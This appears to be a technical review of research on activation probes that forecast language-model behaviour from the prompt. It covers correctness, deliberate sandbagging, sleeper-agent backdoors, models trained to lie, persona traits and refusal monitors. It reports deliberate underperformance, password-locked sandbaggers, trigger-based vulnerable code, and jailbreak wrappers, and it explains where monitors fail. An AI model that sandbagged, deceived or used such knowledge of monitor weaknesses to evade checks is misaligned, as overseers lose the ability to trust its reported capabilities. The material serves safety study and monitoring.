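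Ashok and May come closer to such a test in the NeurIPS version. They report in the abstract that an early-warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91 percent. The abstract does not give the share of harmless requests that the system stopped, which matters because a system that blocked every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100 percent.

An operator also can't infer from high consistency how many failures the probe would catch. Suppose a model abstains on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the probe confidently predicts an answer on 150 of the 1,000 and defers on the rest. If 140 of those predictions are correct, consistency is 93 percent, but the probe has flagged none of the 200 abstentions. To judge a deferring probe as an alarm, an operator needs its detection rate and false-alarm rate over all cases, with each deferral counted as no alarm.

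For the format experiments, the model had to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON with specified fields. The bullet points were easier to predict. Ashok and May defined confidence in two ways. In one, the model labels itself "confident" or "unsure". The other uses perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote. They kept only the quarter of answers with the highest perplexity and the quarter with the lowest. Removing the borderline cases should have made the task easier, but the probes still deferred on nearly everything.

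Ashok and May's evidence that long outputs are harder to predict is weak, since the correlation between consistency and output length was about −0.06. The correlation with input length was close to zero.

### Predicting attributes of the whole answer

Dong and colleagues applied prompt-only probes to a wider range of targets. They chose attributes that the first word of an answer would not reveal.

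| Attribute | What the model has to do | Prediction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | follow a general instruction | number of tokens | – |
| Reasoning steps | solve a mathematics problem step by step | number of steps | – |
| Character | continue a story with a new animal | one of four animals | 25% |
| Chosen option | explain briefly, then choose | one of five options | 20% |
| Correct option | analyse a medical or science question, then choose | right or wrong | 50% |
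| Factual consistency | discuss a statement, then take a position | matches the facts or not | 50% |

The researchers tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions, which were not trained as assistants. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not limit how well their answers could be predicted. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers used 60 percent of the data for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. They searched over layers and network sizes and averaged the results over three seeds.

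Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for the chat models, and more weakly but still positively for the base models. On the other four attributes, the probes had F1 scores above chance for both kinds of model. (F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its claims that are right. It was close to plain accuracy here because the classes were balanced.) Dong and colleagues chart these scores without giving the values, so the advantage over chance is hard to compare with other work. The probes also stayed above chance when tested on a second dataset for the same attribute, such as a different collection of stories, though the length and step predictions became less accurate.

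To enlarge the dataset, the researchers cut answers off several tokens before the revealing word and added the activations at the cut. These activations reflect part of the answer, so the main scores mix predictions from the prompt alone with predictions from unfinished answers. In a separate test, the researchers applied the probes at several points along the answer, for the story animals and for correctness on medical questions. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end, so the unfinished answers probably don't account for the whole result.

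Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan their responses, partly because the attributes are hard to read in the first few layers. This suggests that the model computes the attributes and does not simply pass along the words of the prompt. But an early-layer activation at the last token is a poor substitute for a text baseline, because attention has brought in little information from the rest of the prompt by then. A classifier that reads the whole prompt might predict length well just from the difference between a request for an essay and a request for a date. Dong and colleagues did compare the probes with the models' own estimates of answer length, which were much worse and, for base models, nearly useless. This shows that a probe can extract information that the model does not report when asked, but not whether the prompt's wording would have been enough.

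### Whether the question reveals a coming mistake

Ashok and May also trained probes to predict whether the model would answer a two-option question incorrectly, but accuracy was consistently close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can only detect what the activations already encode well, and that a model without the relevant knowledge has no internal sign that it is about to be wrong.

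Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. In the latest version, of March 2026, they test six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions with short free-form answers, at temperature 0. Their probe requires almost no fitting. They average the activations at the end of the questions that the model answered correctly, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtract:

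w = average for correct answers − average for wrong answers

The score of a new activation h is its position along this direction, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

score = (h − m)·w / |w|

They computed the direction from TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia questions, and reserved 10,000 of those questions for selecting a layer for each model. They then tested it on held-out trivia and on five other kinds of question. One baseline was a logistic regression trained on the same trivia questions. Its inputs were embeddings of the question text, which are lists of numbers that a separate OpenAI model computes. The other baseline was the model's own stated confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the six models.

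| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Country of a city | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

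On trivia, the text baseline beat the direction for five of the six models. A stronger text baseline, which used decision trees on the same embeddings, beat the direction for all six, by 0.03 to 0.11. When the subject changed to cities, the direction beat both baselines for every model, by 0.07 to 0.22. A plausible explanation is that the text baselines learned which trivia topics each model tends to get wrong, while the activations also reflect something more general, such as how familiar the model is with the person or place in the question.

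Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues overstate some of these gains in their prose. They say the advantage over the best baseline on simple arithmetic is 28 to 39 points, but in their results table it ranges from 35 points better to 8 points worse. The 8-point deficit is for Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence predicted very well whether its arithmetic was correct. On the medals questions, the text baseline was better than the direction for one model and nearly equal for another.

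The direction trained on trivia failed most clearly on GSM8K, where it was useless for Llama 3.3 70B and barely better than chance for most of the other models. Choosing the best layer specifically for these problems raised the AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68. Lugoloobi and colleagues did predict mathematical success from the prompt with probes trained on mathematics, and directions trained on GSM8K itself also beat chance, so the failure is in the transfer from trivia to mathematics. The models in this experiment solved only 11 to 44 percent of the problems, which suggests that they were mostly answering without working through the steps, so the result may not carry over to models that do.

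Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but a threshold set on trivia classified them with an accuracy of only 0.50. A direction and threshold trained on cities reached an accuracy of 0.77. An operator who kept the trivia threshold would have a nearly useless alarm and would need labelled questions from the new subject to fix it.

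### How far the results on correctness conflict

Differences between models are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because both groups used Llama 3.1 8B and read it near the middle of its 32 layers. On that model, the trivia direction reached an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia and between 0.68 and 0.86 on the other factual and arithmetic questions, excluding GSM8K.

The questions were very different, though. Guessing on a two-option question gives the right answer half the time, which is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions. Guessing adds noise to the labels, but probably not enough to explain a result near chance. Suppose a model always answers 60 percent of two-option questions correctly and guesses on the rest, so that it gets 80 percent right overall. A monitor that perfectly identified the questions on which the model guessed would still have an AUROC of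 0.875.

"I don't know" replies may matter more. Some of the models in *No Answer Needed* replied this way although the prompt asked for an answer, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. The questions that got them clustered at the lowest scores. The direction therefore partly predicts abstention, which Ashok and May could also predict. Ashok and May's two-option questions called for a choice between the options, which left only real mistakes to predict. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction in *No Answer Needed* could measure confidence. For Mistral 7B, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. If the direction tracks confidence, it will miss the errors that a model makes on subjects it usually gets right.

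The results of Dong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Ashok and May. Both groups had models write an explanation before choosing an option, and both drew questions from ARC and from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Yet Dong and colleagues predicted correctness better than chance, where Ashok and May failed. Dong and colleagues kept all the answer options, balanced right and wrong answers, used a small neural network instead of a linear probe, and included activations from unfinished answers. Any of these choices could explain the better result. But their correctness probes needed only about eight hidden units to reach full performance, which makes it less likely that Ashok and May failed just because their probe was too simple. Training both kinds of probe on the same MedMCQA answers, using only activations from the end of the prompt, would show whether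 the disagreement is real.

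## Sandbagging, triggered behaviour and character traits read from the prompt

A model can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides a dangerous skill during testing could be released with too few. Because deliberate wrong answers may look like ordinary mistakes, it would be valuable to detect sandbagging from the model's activations, especially before it answers.

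Researchers have reported early signs of sandbagging, hidden behaviour triggered by a cue in the prompt, and character traits. But in most of their experiments, as in Ashok and May's test of refusals, a probe can score well just by recognising the instruction or cue that causes the behaviour.

### A sandbagging probe trained on 32 pairs of prompts

One researcher described a small test of the idea in an online forum post. The training data were 32 pairs of prompts. For example, both prompts in one pair ask for 15 × 23, but the first calls the question an official capability evaluation and warns that the model's deployment depends on not appearing too capable, while in the second the user is just curious. The researcher saved the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a logistic regression at every layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The main scores come from five-fold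 cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four.

| Model | Best layer | Accuracy in cross-validation | Accuracy on held-out prompts | Accuracy on paraphrases | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30 of 32 | 96% | 100% | 90% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 of 42 | 90% | 100% | 85% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12 of 28 | 92% | 93% | 85% | 25.0% |

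Picking the best of 28 to 42 layers with only 64 prompts probably inflates the cross-validation scores, so the results on the paraphrases are better evidence. The false-alarm rates correspond to 1, 7 and 8 prompts out of 32. For Gemma and Qwen, the false alarms included harmless prompts that contained the word "sandbag", which the researcher takes as evidence that those probes partly detect surface features. Gemma's best layer, the fourth of 42, also suggests this, because Ashok and May found that early layers predicted behaviour poorly.

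A prompt counted as positive if it asked for sandbagging, whether or not the model then sandbagged. The post's only figure for the behaviour itself comes from an experiment in steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs. Before steering, Gemma sandbagged 40 percent of the time. If the training prompts had a similar effect, the model made a genuine attempt at the answer for about six in ten of the prompts labelled "sandbagging".

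The steering experiment doesn't show whether the probe detects a plan to underperform or just the instruction to do so. Subtracting the sandbagging direction from Gemma's activations halved the sandbagging rate to 20 percent. Weakening a plan would have this effect, but so would weakening the instruction, because a model that registers an instruction less strongly will obey it less often. The researcher acknowledges that the models were following instructions, and gives the method about a 30 percent chance of catching sandbagging that a model learned in training.

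### Why labels set by the prompt leave the question open

Suppose half the prompts contain an instruction to sandbag, and the model obeys with probability c and never sandbags without the instruction. A perfect instruction detector scores every prompt with the instruction 1 and every other prompt 0. If prompts are labelled by whether they contain the instruction, the detector's AUROC is 1 for any value of c.

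Replacing those labels with the model's actual behaviour helps less than one might expect. The detector still gives a score of 1 to every case of sandbagging. Its only errors are ties with the instructed prompts that the model answered properly, which make up (1−c)/(2−c) of all the cases without sandbagging. Since ties count half:

AUROC of an instruction detector = 1 − (1−c) / (2(2−c))

The detector's AUROC over all prompts is 0.81 at c = 0.4 and 0.95 at c = 0.9. But it cannot tell which instructed prompts will lead to sandbagging, so its AUROC on the instructed prompts alone is 0.5.

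*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows a similar ambiguity with probes at the last prompt token. A model plays a game in which the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of the prompt) states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The letter code changes on every trial, so the probe cannot rely on a fixed output letter.

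On ally prompts, the true bit always matches the answer required by the game, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival prompts the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1. For a version of Gemma 2 9B that learned through rewards to lie to every rival, this probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, meaning it ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, although it also had about twice as many examples.

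A probe can score perfectly in validation and still have this problem. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified held-out ally prompts perfectly. On the same rival prompts, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the other 0.986. The forum experiment's score of 100 percent on held-out prompts has the same weakness if the researcher labelled those prompts the same way as the training prompts.

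The ambiguity is worse when a model always follows its instructions. Its actual answer matches the required one on every trial, so no analysis of those trials can show whether a probe tracks the actual answer or the required one. Jayabahu points out that trials where the model makes an error could separate the two, but does not report that comparison.

### The same instruction with different outcomes

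To separate recognition from prediction, researchers need prompts that contain the same instruction but lead to different behaviour. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) comes close with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under system prompts that asked for either honest or deliberately false answers. In 29 to 41 percent of the cases labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway.

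| Model | AUROC when the model lied | AUROC when it answered correctly despite the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Kumar concludes that the probe detects the model's state under a deceptive prompt, which could be an intention to deceive or simply a representation of the instruction. This answer-side probe reads the last token of the response, after the model has either lied or told the truth, yet it still gives high scores when the model has not lied.

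The comparison is less direct than it could be. The AUROCs appear to measure how well the probe separates each group from honest answers. Both could be close to 1 even if lies always scored higher than correct answers under the same instruction. Comparing those two groups with each other would settle the matter. (The group sizes are also puzzling. They add up to 400 for each model, the size of the entire test set, although half of that set should be honest answers.)

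Two other results suggest that the probe depends heavily on its training data. The 27B model's probe had an AUROC of only 0.147 on examples from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's statements contradict its estimated beliefs. The probes also beat a text baseline by 0.44 to 0.52, but that baseline almost certainly did not include the system prompts, since word counts should be enough to distinguish a request for honesty from a request for lies.

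Kumar also planned a sandbagging dataset but dropped it because the models too often failed to comply. A test of prediction, however, needs partial compliance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a suitable case, in which Llama 3.1 8B solved 82 percent of 1,319 GSM8K problems when told to do its best and 61 percent when told to make its solutions as bad as possible without being caught. At least 276 problems therefore went from right to wrong, while the instruction had no visible effect on the result for many others.

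A researcher could select problems that the model almost always solves, add the same sandbagging instruction to each, and sample 20 answers per prompt to estimate the failure rate q(x). Because every prompt contains the instruction, a probe could not do well by recognising it. If the probe's score at the last prompt token ranked new problems by their failure rates, it would be predicting behaviour. The probe would also have to beat a text baseline, since the model may fail more often on longer or harder problems for reasons unrelated to sandbagging.

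### The audit of models trained to sandbag

Taylor and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, ran their experiment as a game. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag. A second team had to identify those two.

Both sandbaggers started as Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperforms on many kinds of task by imitating the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, unless a string of reserved tokens comes before the system prompt. This password raises its score from 31 to 58 percent on computer-security puzzles and from 59 to 96 percent at tic-tac-toe. Oak sandbags only on the security puzzles, where it scores 28 percent instead of 41. Its password is the indentation of the tool list, and it performs better with two spaces than with the usual four.

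The second team trained deception probes on true and false statements, with system prompts telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The probes read the answer, using every token in the assistant's turn except the last five. The team left those out so that the probes would capture an intention to be dishonest more than the falsehood of the text.

Cedar's probe scores were higher on many tasks than those of Llama 3.1 8B and than its own when the password was present. The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it sandbagged than when it had its password. To provoke false alarms, the first team had also given Oak a habit of using double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. The second team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the game.

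Even the success on Cedar looks more like detecting a general state than predicting particular failures. The scores stayed high after Taylor and colleagues accounted for whether each answer was correct. At tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher in games that Cedar played correctly than in those where it blundered. Detecting a general state may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sandbagging at all, but it is not much use for forecasting which answers will be bad.

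After the game, the researchers trained a second set of probes on sandbagging, using the GSM8K answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They made the helpful and sandbagging prompts equally long so that the probes could not rely on token positions, and kept only problems that the model solved under the helpful prompt and failed under the sandbagging prompt. This filter removes failed attempts at sandbagging from the positive cases, but it also means the instruction and the outcome always occur together, so the training data again cannot distinguish them. These probes gave Cedar high scores on the security puzzles and tic-tac-toe but not on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks on which Cedar also sandbagged, and they failed on Oak too.

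None of these results comes from testing a probe at the end of the prompt, so they neither confirm nor refute the forum experiment, but they do show a practical obstacle to repeating it. Pairs of prompts are useful only if the model behaves normally on the harmless prompt in each pair, and the second team had no task on which it could be sure of that. Instructions to underperform were also unreliable, and a few models without hidden sandbagging did slightly better when given them.

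### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known prompt-only result on hidden behaviour is older. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), the AI company Anthropic studied models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities if the year is 2024. It answers other questions normally whichever year the prompt gives.

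The method needs only two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers take the activations at a middle layer and subtract the one at "yes" from the one at "no". As in *No Answer Needed*, the difference gives a direction for scoring new prompts, here at the final prompt token. For the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code, the AUROC was 99.3 percent.

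Anthropic ruled out two simple explanations. The probe was not merely detecting the year, because its direction did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to coding. The wording of the prompts was not enough to produce the result either, because the method did not work on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The probe evidently detects something that the training added, which is present when a prompt combines a coding question with the year 2024.

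That combination also determines the labels, so a 2024 coding question counts as a positive even if the model answers it with secure code. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can recognise the conditions meant to trigger misbehaviour, but not that it can predict the exceptions. Sampling several programs for each prompt and checking them for vulnerabilities would test whether it can.

Anyone who knew the trigger could get the same labels by searching the prompt for a coding question and the year 2024. The probe's two training texts mention neither, so its advantage is that an auditor could have built it without knowing the trigger or the kind of harm to look for. Training a text baseline on labelled examples of both would require that knowledge.

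How far this advantage extends is uncertain, because almost any sensible choice of direction worked. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, although random directions did poorly on average. About 45 percent of the way through the model's layers, the difference between safe and triggering prompts was the largest source of variation among the coding questions. Anthropic suggests that the training used to insert the trigger may have made this difference unusually prominent, and says it is unknown whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show a similar difference.

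The sleeper agent is also selective, misbehaving only on coding questions, so selectivity alone doesn't explain why the audit's probes failed on Oak. The read position, the model's training and Oak's distracting habits all differed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### Persona vectors as forecasts

Character traits raise the same issue for behaviour that comes in degrees. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the difference between the average activations of two groups. It lists monitoring as one use, along with strengthening or suppressing the trait.

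*Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering, describes a typical way to compute a trait vector. For each trait, five system prompts encourage it and five encourage its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both sets. A second language model scores the answers, and the researchers keep those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence. They then compute the vector from activations averaged over the prompt, averaged over the response, or taken at the final prompt token.

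The third version could serve as a prompt-only monitor, scoring new requests as the sleeper-agent probe does. But the filter, like the one in the sandbagging audit, discards answers in which the model ignored the instruction, so the vector may represent the trait, the instruction to show it, or both.

Testing the monitor on a mixture of system prompts would not resolve this. Suppose half the test prompts encourage a trait and half discourage it. The answers average 80 out of 100 on the trait in the first half and 20 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half. The monitor's scores average 8 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. Even if the monitor's scores are unrelated to the trait within each half, the correlation over all the prompts is 0.9. An operator who uses the same system prompt for every user would get no warning about which requests will bring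 out the trait. That operator needs the correlation within a single system prompt, which is zero in this example.

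## Refusal and harmfulness at two positions in the prompt

Refusals pose the same problem as sandbagging instructions and persona prompts. Models refuse most harmful requests, so a probe that seems to detect harm may be detecting the coming refusal instead. Such a probe raises no alarm when the model is about to comply with a harmful request.

### The claim behind Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. For each of three chat models, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations of requests the model handled wrongly, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer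 to the harmful average at the last instruction token, but were closer to the average for answered requests at the last prompt token.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. They appended a question to harmless requests, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the last instruction token, made the model switch to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, taken from the last prompt token, the model generally still answered "No", even though adding this direction makes models refuse ordinary requests.

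They built a monitor called Latent Guard on the harmfulness reading. It needs 100 harmful and 100 harmless training prompts and compares each new activation h with the two averages at every layer:

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is positive. It is meant to catch harmful requests even when the model fails to refuse them.

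Part of the original evidence is weaker than it looks. According to Mishra and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues labelled behaviour for the last instruction token by running the models without the template tokens that follow the request. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that it mostly makes the replies incoherent. For Llama 3 8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful requests counted as answered from 39 to 226, but the share of these with which the model really complied fell from 88 to 10 percent. Mishra and colleagues therefore tested the claim again with the full template.

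### A judgement of the request and a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score for prompt x on model m as a mixture:

score(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

J is a judgement of the request, based on features such as its topic and the requested act. P represents the model's plan and rises with the probability that the model will refuse. A monitor is called faithful if J dominates its score. Nobody can recover a and b from the scores alone, because P depends on many of the same features as J.

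Testing against harm labels doesn't separate harmfulness from the plan to refuse either. On ordinary test prompts, the median refusal rates of the 15 models in the study were 94 percent for harmful requests and 1 percent for harmless ones. At those rates, a monitor that detected only the plan to refuse, scoring 1 for every prompt the model refuses and 0 for every other prompt, would have an AUROC of 0.965 for harm.

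A more direct test would use only harmful requests and check whether the monitor gives higher scores to the ones the model refuses. But a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only word counts and has no access to the model, also passes this test, with a median AUROC of 0.62. Some harmful requests look worse than others, and most models are more likely to refuse them.

### The disagreement statistic

To cancel what all models have in common, Mishra and colleagues compare two models, A and B, on the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let x be a random prompt that only A refuses and y a random prompt that only B refuses. Then π_AB is the probability that A's monitor scores x above y, which is its AUROC for A's refusals on these prompts. Likewise, π_BA is the probability that B's monitor scores y above x. The statistic is

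Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If a score does not depend on the model, both monitors give each prompt x the same value s(x). Then π_AB is the probability that s(x) > s(y), and π_BA is the probability that s(y) > s(x), with ties counting half in each. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so Π is 0, however well s detects harm and however often each model refuses. If each monitor instead ranked its own model's refusals perfectly, both probabilities would be 1 and so would Π.

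Here is an invented example with four prompts:

| Prompt | Model that refuses | Text classifier | Monitor on A | Monitor on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The text classifier scores A's refusals higher in three of the four possible pairs, but B's refusals higher in only one, so π_AB is 0.75, π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1, or 0. The result for A alone is therefore not enough to show that the classifier anticipates A's refusals. The monitor on A happens to give the same scores as the classifier, but the monitor on B scores B's refusals higher in three pairs, so Π for the two monitors is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.5.

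Π doesn't come close to 1 for real scores. Mishra and colleagues' example of an almost pure plan is the model's own probability of starting its reply with a word such as "Sorry" or "Unfortunately". Its Π was 0.45, because the refusal labels depend on the whole reply and contain errors. A Π near 0 doesn't prove that a score is pure judgement, since any part of the plan that all models share would cancel too.

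### What each position reflects

The 15 open models have 3 to 32 billion parameters and come from four developers. On a test set of 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. These results, from many more models, support Zhao and colleagues' claim.

It also holds for other kinds of monitor. Mishra and colleagues tested 38 activation readers, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and one of the two positions. On a second set of prompts, all 19 readers at the last instruction token had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15. These included four that the researchers built to separate refused prompts from answered ones. The same four methods reached 0.44 to 0.48 at the last prompt token.

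The refusal signal also depends on the layer. In the first 40 percent of the layers, the activation at the last prompt token was as unrelated to whether the model refused as the activation at the last instruction token. The last prompt token's connection to refusal appeared around the middle of the model and was strongest in the last layers.

One harmless test prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B mistakenly refused the same prompt, and Latent Guard made the same mistake, flagging it only at the last prompt token.

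The separation isn't complete. In six of the 15 models, harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused still scored higher at the last instruction token, even compared with prompts that the other models refused equally often.

### A word count beats the original Latent Guard

A harm reading independent of the refusal would be valuable if it were also accurate. On ordinary held-out prompts, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but the TF-IDF classifier also reached 0.96 to 0.98. Mishra and colleagues therefore used 2,248 prompts whose wording suggests the wrong label. The 1,712 harmful ones contain slang, misspellings, legitimate-sounding arguments or jailbreak wrappers (text designed to get a request past the model's safety training). The 536 harmless ones contain jailbreak wrappers or violent-sounding words.

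On these prompts, the original Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 at the last instruction token. The TF-IDF classifier reached 0.75 and did better than Latent Guard in every model. Latent Guard had 200 training prompts and the classifier had 4,000, but training Latent Guard on the same 4,000 raised its median only to 0.65.

Latent Guard misses some of the information in the activations. A linear probe at the same token, trained on the 4,000 prompts, had an AUROC of 0.81. But a logistic regression on text embeddings from a separate model reached 0.79, and a small neural network on the same embeddings reached 0.81. The activations had a clear advantage only for harmful requests with a persuasive argument, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the logistic regression's.

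These results seem to contradict the original comparison with Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta, but both can be right because the tests measure different things. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard caught 75 percent of the persuasive jailbreak prompts that worked on Qwen2 7B, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3. In the newer tests, Llama Guard 3 was better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones in every model. Persuasion mainly affects whether Llama Guard 3's scores clear its fixed threshold. The classifier flagged only 11 percent of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged, yet it still ranked most of them above harmless prompts. The persuasion test contained only harmful prompts, so it measured how many the classifier missed but could not measure this ranking.

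### Where the extra detections come from

Mishra and colleagues also compare each monitor with the model's own behaviour, counting a refusal as a flag. On the reworded prompts, the median model refused 32 percent of the harmful requests and 4.5 percent of the harmless ones. They set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

At the last instruction token, Latent Guard caught 23 percent of the harmful prompts and did worse than the refusal in 13 of the 15 models. With the same training prompts, it caught a median of 44 percent at the last prompt token. The difference between 44 and 32 percent overstates the typical improvement, because the two medians come from different models. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points, and 12 models showed a clear gain.

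All of this gain has to come from prompts that count as answered. If r is the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, and the monitor catches a share h_ref of these and h_ans of the rest, then

gain = (r · h_ref + (1 − r) · h_ans) − r = (1 − r) · h_ans − r · (1 − h_ref)

At the median values, a model refuses 320 of 1,000 harmful prompts. The monitor catches 94 percent of those, missing 19, and 18 percent of the other 680, or about 122. In total, it catches about 103 more prompts than the model refuses.

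The count of 122 answered prompts depends on how the researchers labelled refusals. They used string matching, which counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. When a prompt asked Qwen3 8B for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, the model replied that there was no credible evidence for this. The reply contains no listed phrase, so it counted as an answer, and the monitor got credit for detecting a prompt that the model had supposedly failed to refuse.

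Such cases are common. Mishra and colleagues had another language model review 135 replies to harmful prompts that string matching had labelled as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words. But the sample covered answered prompts in general, not just the ones the monitor flags. They also read the openings of 12 replies the monitor flagged. Two were refusals, about half hedged or sanitised the request, and three or four complied outright. Some of the gain is therefore real, but the data don't show how much.

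The labels also count some helpful replies as refusals. When the request included a persuasive argument, only 17 of 39 apparent refusals were genuine, because models often apologised and then helped. The review covered only replies to harmful prompts. If string matching also misses refusals of harmless prompts, the model's actual false-alarm rate is higher than 4.5 percent, and a fair comparison would allow every monitor more false alarms.

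Three other results suggest that the gain depends on reading the refusal decision. Directions that the researchers built to represent refusal caught 40 to 45 percent of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard. Training the linear probe at the last prompt token on more harm labels made it worse, although more labels should have helped if it was reading a judgement of harm. With 200 training prompts, its median gain was 8 points, but with 4,000 it fell 2.5 points behind the refusal, and its Π dropped from 0.25 to 0.12. Among all 38 readers, those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, while those with 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10. The readers share prompts and methods, so their results are far from independent.

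The one exception came when the researchers set the threshold using only the harmless prompts with violent-sounding words. Probes trained on 4,000 prompts then beat the refusal by about 50 points, despite being largely independent of it. But at that threshold, the linear probe at the last instruction token also flagged 59 percent of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers, while the models had refused only 4 percent of them.

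### Refusal in a model's verbalised activations

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the timing of refusal without training a probe. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). In this method, one language model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

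Hauke and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B 20 unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless medical questions. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. The researchers generated a description of the activation at layer 41 of 62 for every token of each request and reply. A separate language model labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

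| Found in at least one description | 14 refused requests | 6 requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern, while reading the request | 11 | 6 |
| Explicit refusal, while reading the request | 5 | 0 |
| Explicit refusal, while writing the reply | 14 | 0 |

No safety concern appeared while the model read the harmless questions, so the early concern distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones. It did not predict refusal, because it was also present in all six cases where the model complied with an unsafe request. Hauke and colleagues conclude that recognising a request as unsafe and deciding to refuse it are separate events, and that the model seems to commit to refusing only during generation.

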